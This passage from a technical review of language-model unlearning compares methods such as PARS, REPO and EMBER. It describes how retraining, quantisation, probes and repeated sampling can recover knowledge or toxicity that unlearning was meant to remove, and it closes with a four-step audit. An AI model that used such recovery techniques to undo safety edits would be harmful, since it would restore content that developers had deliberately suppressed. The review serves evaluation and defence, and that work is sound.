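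where the sum covers $m$ chosen layers and $\phi_\ell^*$ is the probe that best reproduces the forget texts from layer $\ell$ of the current model. A low probe loss means that the texts are easy to recover, so the minus sign trains the model to make recovery harder. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of retention and suppression.

PARS and Align-then-Unlearn both train a model against a reader of its hidden states, but almost every term differs:

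| | Align-then-Unlearn | PARS |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One six-layer head | One output matrix at each of four layers |
| What the reader learns | The meaning of upcoming text in general | The exact tokens of the forget texts |
| What the model must do | Bring the similarity to one vector below $\tau$ | Raise the readers' loss, with no threshold |
| Pressure on the model's own answers | Only indirect | NPO |
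| Protection for other knowledge | The threshold and early stopping | A retain loss |
| What the developer supplies | A name and suitable texts | A forget set and a retain set |

PARS's probes are specialised for recovering the target, which addresses the main weakness of realignment, but the developer again has to define the target by its texts. PARS also shares the problem that Elazar and Goldberg found, because its guarantee depends on the probes being optimal at every step. If they aren't, the model can retain the information even when the probes fail to recover it.

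Reisizadeh and colleagues then used MUSE's news articles to test relearning, the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. They trained each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. SAM in the table is a version of NPO that makes it harder for small parameter changes to undo the unlearning.

| | Verbatim: unlearned | Verbatim: relearned | Questions: unlearned | Questions: relearned | Best of 64 samples | Retained questions |
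|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 | 55.2 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 | 40.3 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 | 41.8 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 | 41.7 |

After relearning, PARS's verbatim score was 26.8, about 35% lower than SAM's 41.3. Its score on questions was about 10% lower than SAM's. The paper's text gives these reductions as 61% and 19%, which its table doesn't support.

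PARS's advantage is smaller on TOFU. It had the lowest score for revealing forgotten answers, 13.0 against 18.6 for NPO and 26.7 for the original model, but after relearning both PARS and NPO scored 20.4. PARS also lowered a score for how likely the forget texts are under the model from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods ended between −3.1 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better, but the texts would presumably not score that low under a model that had never read them, and such an extreme value could show an outsider which texts the developer removed.

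After PARS, the model still reveals much of the information when a user asks repeatedly. The sampling score, which counts the most revealing of 64 random answers, was 80.6 for PARS on the news articles. On TOFU it was 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original model. Some of the revealing answers are lucky guesses, since the model gets 64 attempts. Even so, PARS makes the information harder to reach but doesn't come close to removing it.

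Training took about two hours longer than with NPO on each benchmark and needed 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

### A discriminator at every token

In REPO, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues train the language model against a simpler discriminator. It has a single hidden layer of 16 units and reads the hidden state at every token to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones.

The method works better when the discriminator judges each token separately. When the researchers first averaged hidden states over short segments, the changes to the model spread across neighbouring tokens and the trade-off between detoxification and utility got worse. A purely linear discriminator was also weaker. On GPT-2 small, it reduced toxicity on the toxic test set from 0.281 to 0.136, while a discriminator with a hidden layer reduced it to 0.102.

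They also retrained the models on ten toxic examples. On a separate set of prompts, this raised GPT-2 medium's toxicity from 0.206 to 0.294 for the REPO version and from 0.230 to 0.377 for the NPO version. The original model scored 0.513. On prompts like those used in training, the increases were closer, at 0.053 for REPO and 0.059 for NPO, so REPO's lower final score there came mostly from its lower starting point.

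REPO's results suggest that training against an adversary that targets the unwanted content can make removal last longer. But REPO was tested on toxicity, which shows in the style and wording of many texts, and developers can easily produce labelled examples of it. A birthplace may appear in a single token, and a discriminator that separates texts about King from other texts would also penalise the model for processing his name.

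### Knowledge left in the weights

Relearning works so well partly because many unlearning methods seem to leave the knowledge in place and suppress it. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim et al., 2025) measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer, by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the neurons that had raised the probability should raise it less. With most methods, the larger change was that other neurons had started to lower it.

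In a relearning test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they made the model forget facts about celebrities until accuracy was zero, then retrained it on a tenth of those facts. Accuracy on the rest rose to 68.4% after unlearning with gradient ascent, 52.6% with RMU and 18.3% with NPO. Retraining on 1,000 instructions unrelated to the facts raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%, depending on the unlearning method. With their own method, which penalises growth in the opposing neurons, accuracy rose to 14.8% after retraining on forgotten facts. These percentages look like fractions of a few dozen facts (68.4% is 13 out of 19, for example), so only the large differences are informative.

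Other knowledge may remain in parts of the model that unlearning methods rarely target. A language model first turns each token into a vector from a fixed table, called its token embedding. (These vectors are part of the language model, not the text encoder.) In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that these vectors help a model relearn a concept, because the vector for "Hogwarts" may already contain much of the information that links the word to Harry Potter.

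The EMBER method breaks the vectors of tokens from concept texts and neutral texts into shared components, each active in only 1% of the tokens. It picks out the components concentrated in the concept's own tokens, has a language model check that they fit the concept, and subtracts them. For "Harry", this should remove the part shared with "Hogwarts" and leave the part needed for Prince Harry. EMBER changes at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

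Suslik and colleagues erased 18 concepts by combining EMBER with methods that edit other parts of the model. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions for Llama-3.1-8B. Guessing gives 25%, and the original model scored 84.4%. CRISP and SNMF suppress features associated with the concept in the model's feed-forward layers.

| | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
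| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

The two RMU models seemed to have lost the concept equally before relearning, so the usual test reveals little. The evidence that concept information stays in the token embeddings is indirect, because it comes from the improvement when EMBER edits them. But adding random noise of the same size to the same tokens left accuracy at 76.9%, compared with 45.8% for EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit matters.

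EMBER damages some ordinary uses of the edited words. After one version erased the concept of Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER works only on English tokens, so the concept may remain in other languages.

### Tests that can give a false result

Relearning can make an unlearning method look worse than it is if the test uses the same text as the retraining. In the experiment on MUSE's news articles, SimNPO's verbatim score after relearning was 78.9, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Recovering hidden knowledge can't easily explain a score above the original model's, so the retraining must have newly taught the model some of the text. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing facts that are absent from the retraining data, and *Open-MMUnlearning* does the same.

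A weak test can also make hidden knowledge look erased. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared five optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes, and found that relearning with three of them recovered too little knowledge to count as a test. Training on the forgotten examples recovered far more than training on related substitutes. In *RepSelect* (2026), direct fine-tuning on material about the target was likewise the strongest test for every unlearning method.

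Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, can undo unlearning by accident. Suppose unlearning changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49, and quantisation then rounds it to the nearest tenth. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. A developer should test the quantised version if that is the one people will use.

Spohn and colleagues mention that quantisation and retraining have restored supposedly unlearned knowledge in other models. They suggest that Align-then-Unlearn may resist some attacks on hidden states because it can act on intermediate layers. But they report no test with a newly trained probe, relearning or quantisation, and nobody appears to have published one since. RMU also acts on an intermediate layer and did badly in several of the tests above, so acting on such a layer is, by itself, weak evidence of robustness.

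### An audit in four steps

The audit should use a frozen copy of the final model and facts that the developer did not use to train it or to decide when to stop training. The developer should also run every step on two comparison models. The first is the original model, which shows what each test finds when the knowledge is fully present. The second is a copy of the original trained only to refuse questions about King. If a test finds nothing in that copy, it is probably too weak to detect hidden knowledge.

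1. Train a fresh head from random weights on the same layer, then a classifier whose only task is to detect that King comes next. Test both on new passages that don't already name him, since any model that can read should predict him after seeing his name. If the fresh head predicts King, realignment had fallen behind. If only the classifier does, the information is there but the alignment loss was too general to expose it. If both fail, that layer probably holds little that readers of this kind can use.

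2. Train generative probes at several layers, including those after the head's layer, which unlearning leaves unchanged and which may still be able to reconstruct an answer. Training and test questions should cover different facts, with answers that are hard to guess. A probe that writes "Portland, Maine" when the model itself won't has found suppressed knowledge, provided that it does clearly better than an identical probe trained on shuffled answers.

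3. Sample many answers to each question. An answer with a probability of only 2% appears at least once in 64 independent samples 73% of the time. If the right answer turns up more often than equally plausible wrong ones, such as other towns in Maine, the model still favours it and ordinary users can find it. If the probes succeed but sampling fails, the knowledge is out of reach of ordinary prompts but not necessarily of someone who has the model's weights.

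4. Retrain the model briefly on some facts about King and test it on others, then repeat with unrelated text. More than one training set-up is necessary, because a single failure may reflect a poor choice of optimiser. If facts absent from the retraining data return, they were still in the weights. If the model learns only the facts it has just read, and no faster than invented facts about an invented person, this is the best evidence of the four that the rest is gone. It still applies only to the kinds and amounts of retraining that the developer tried.
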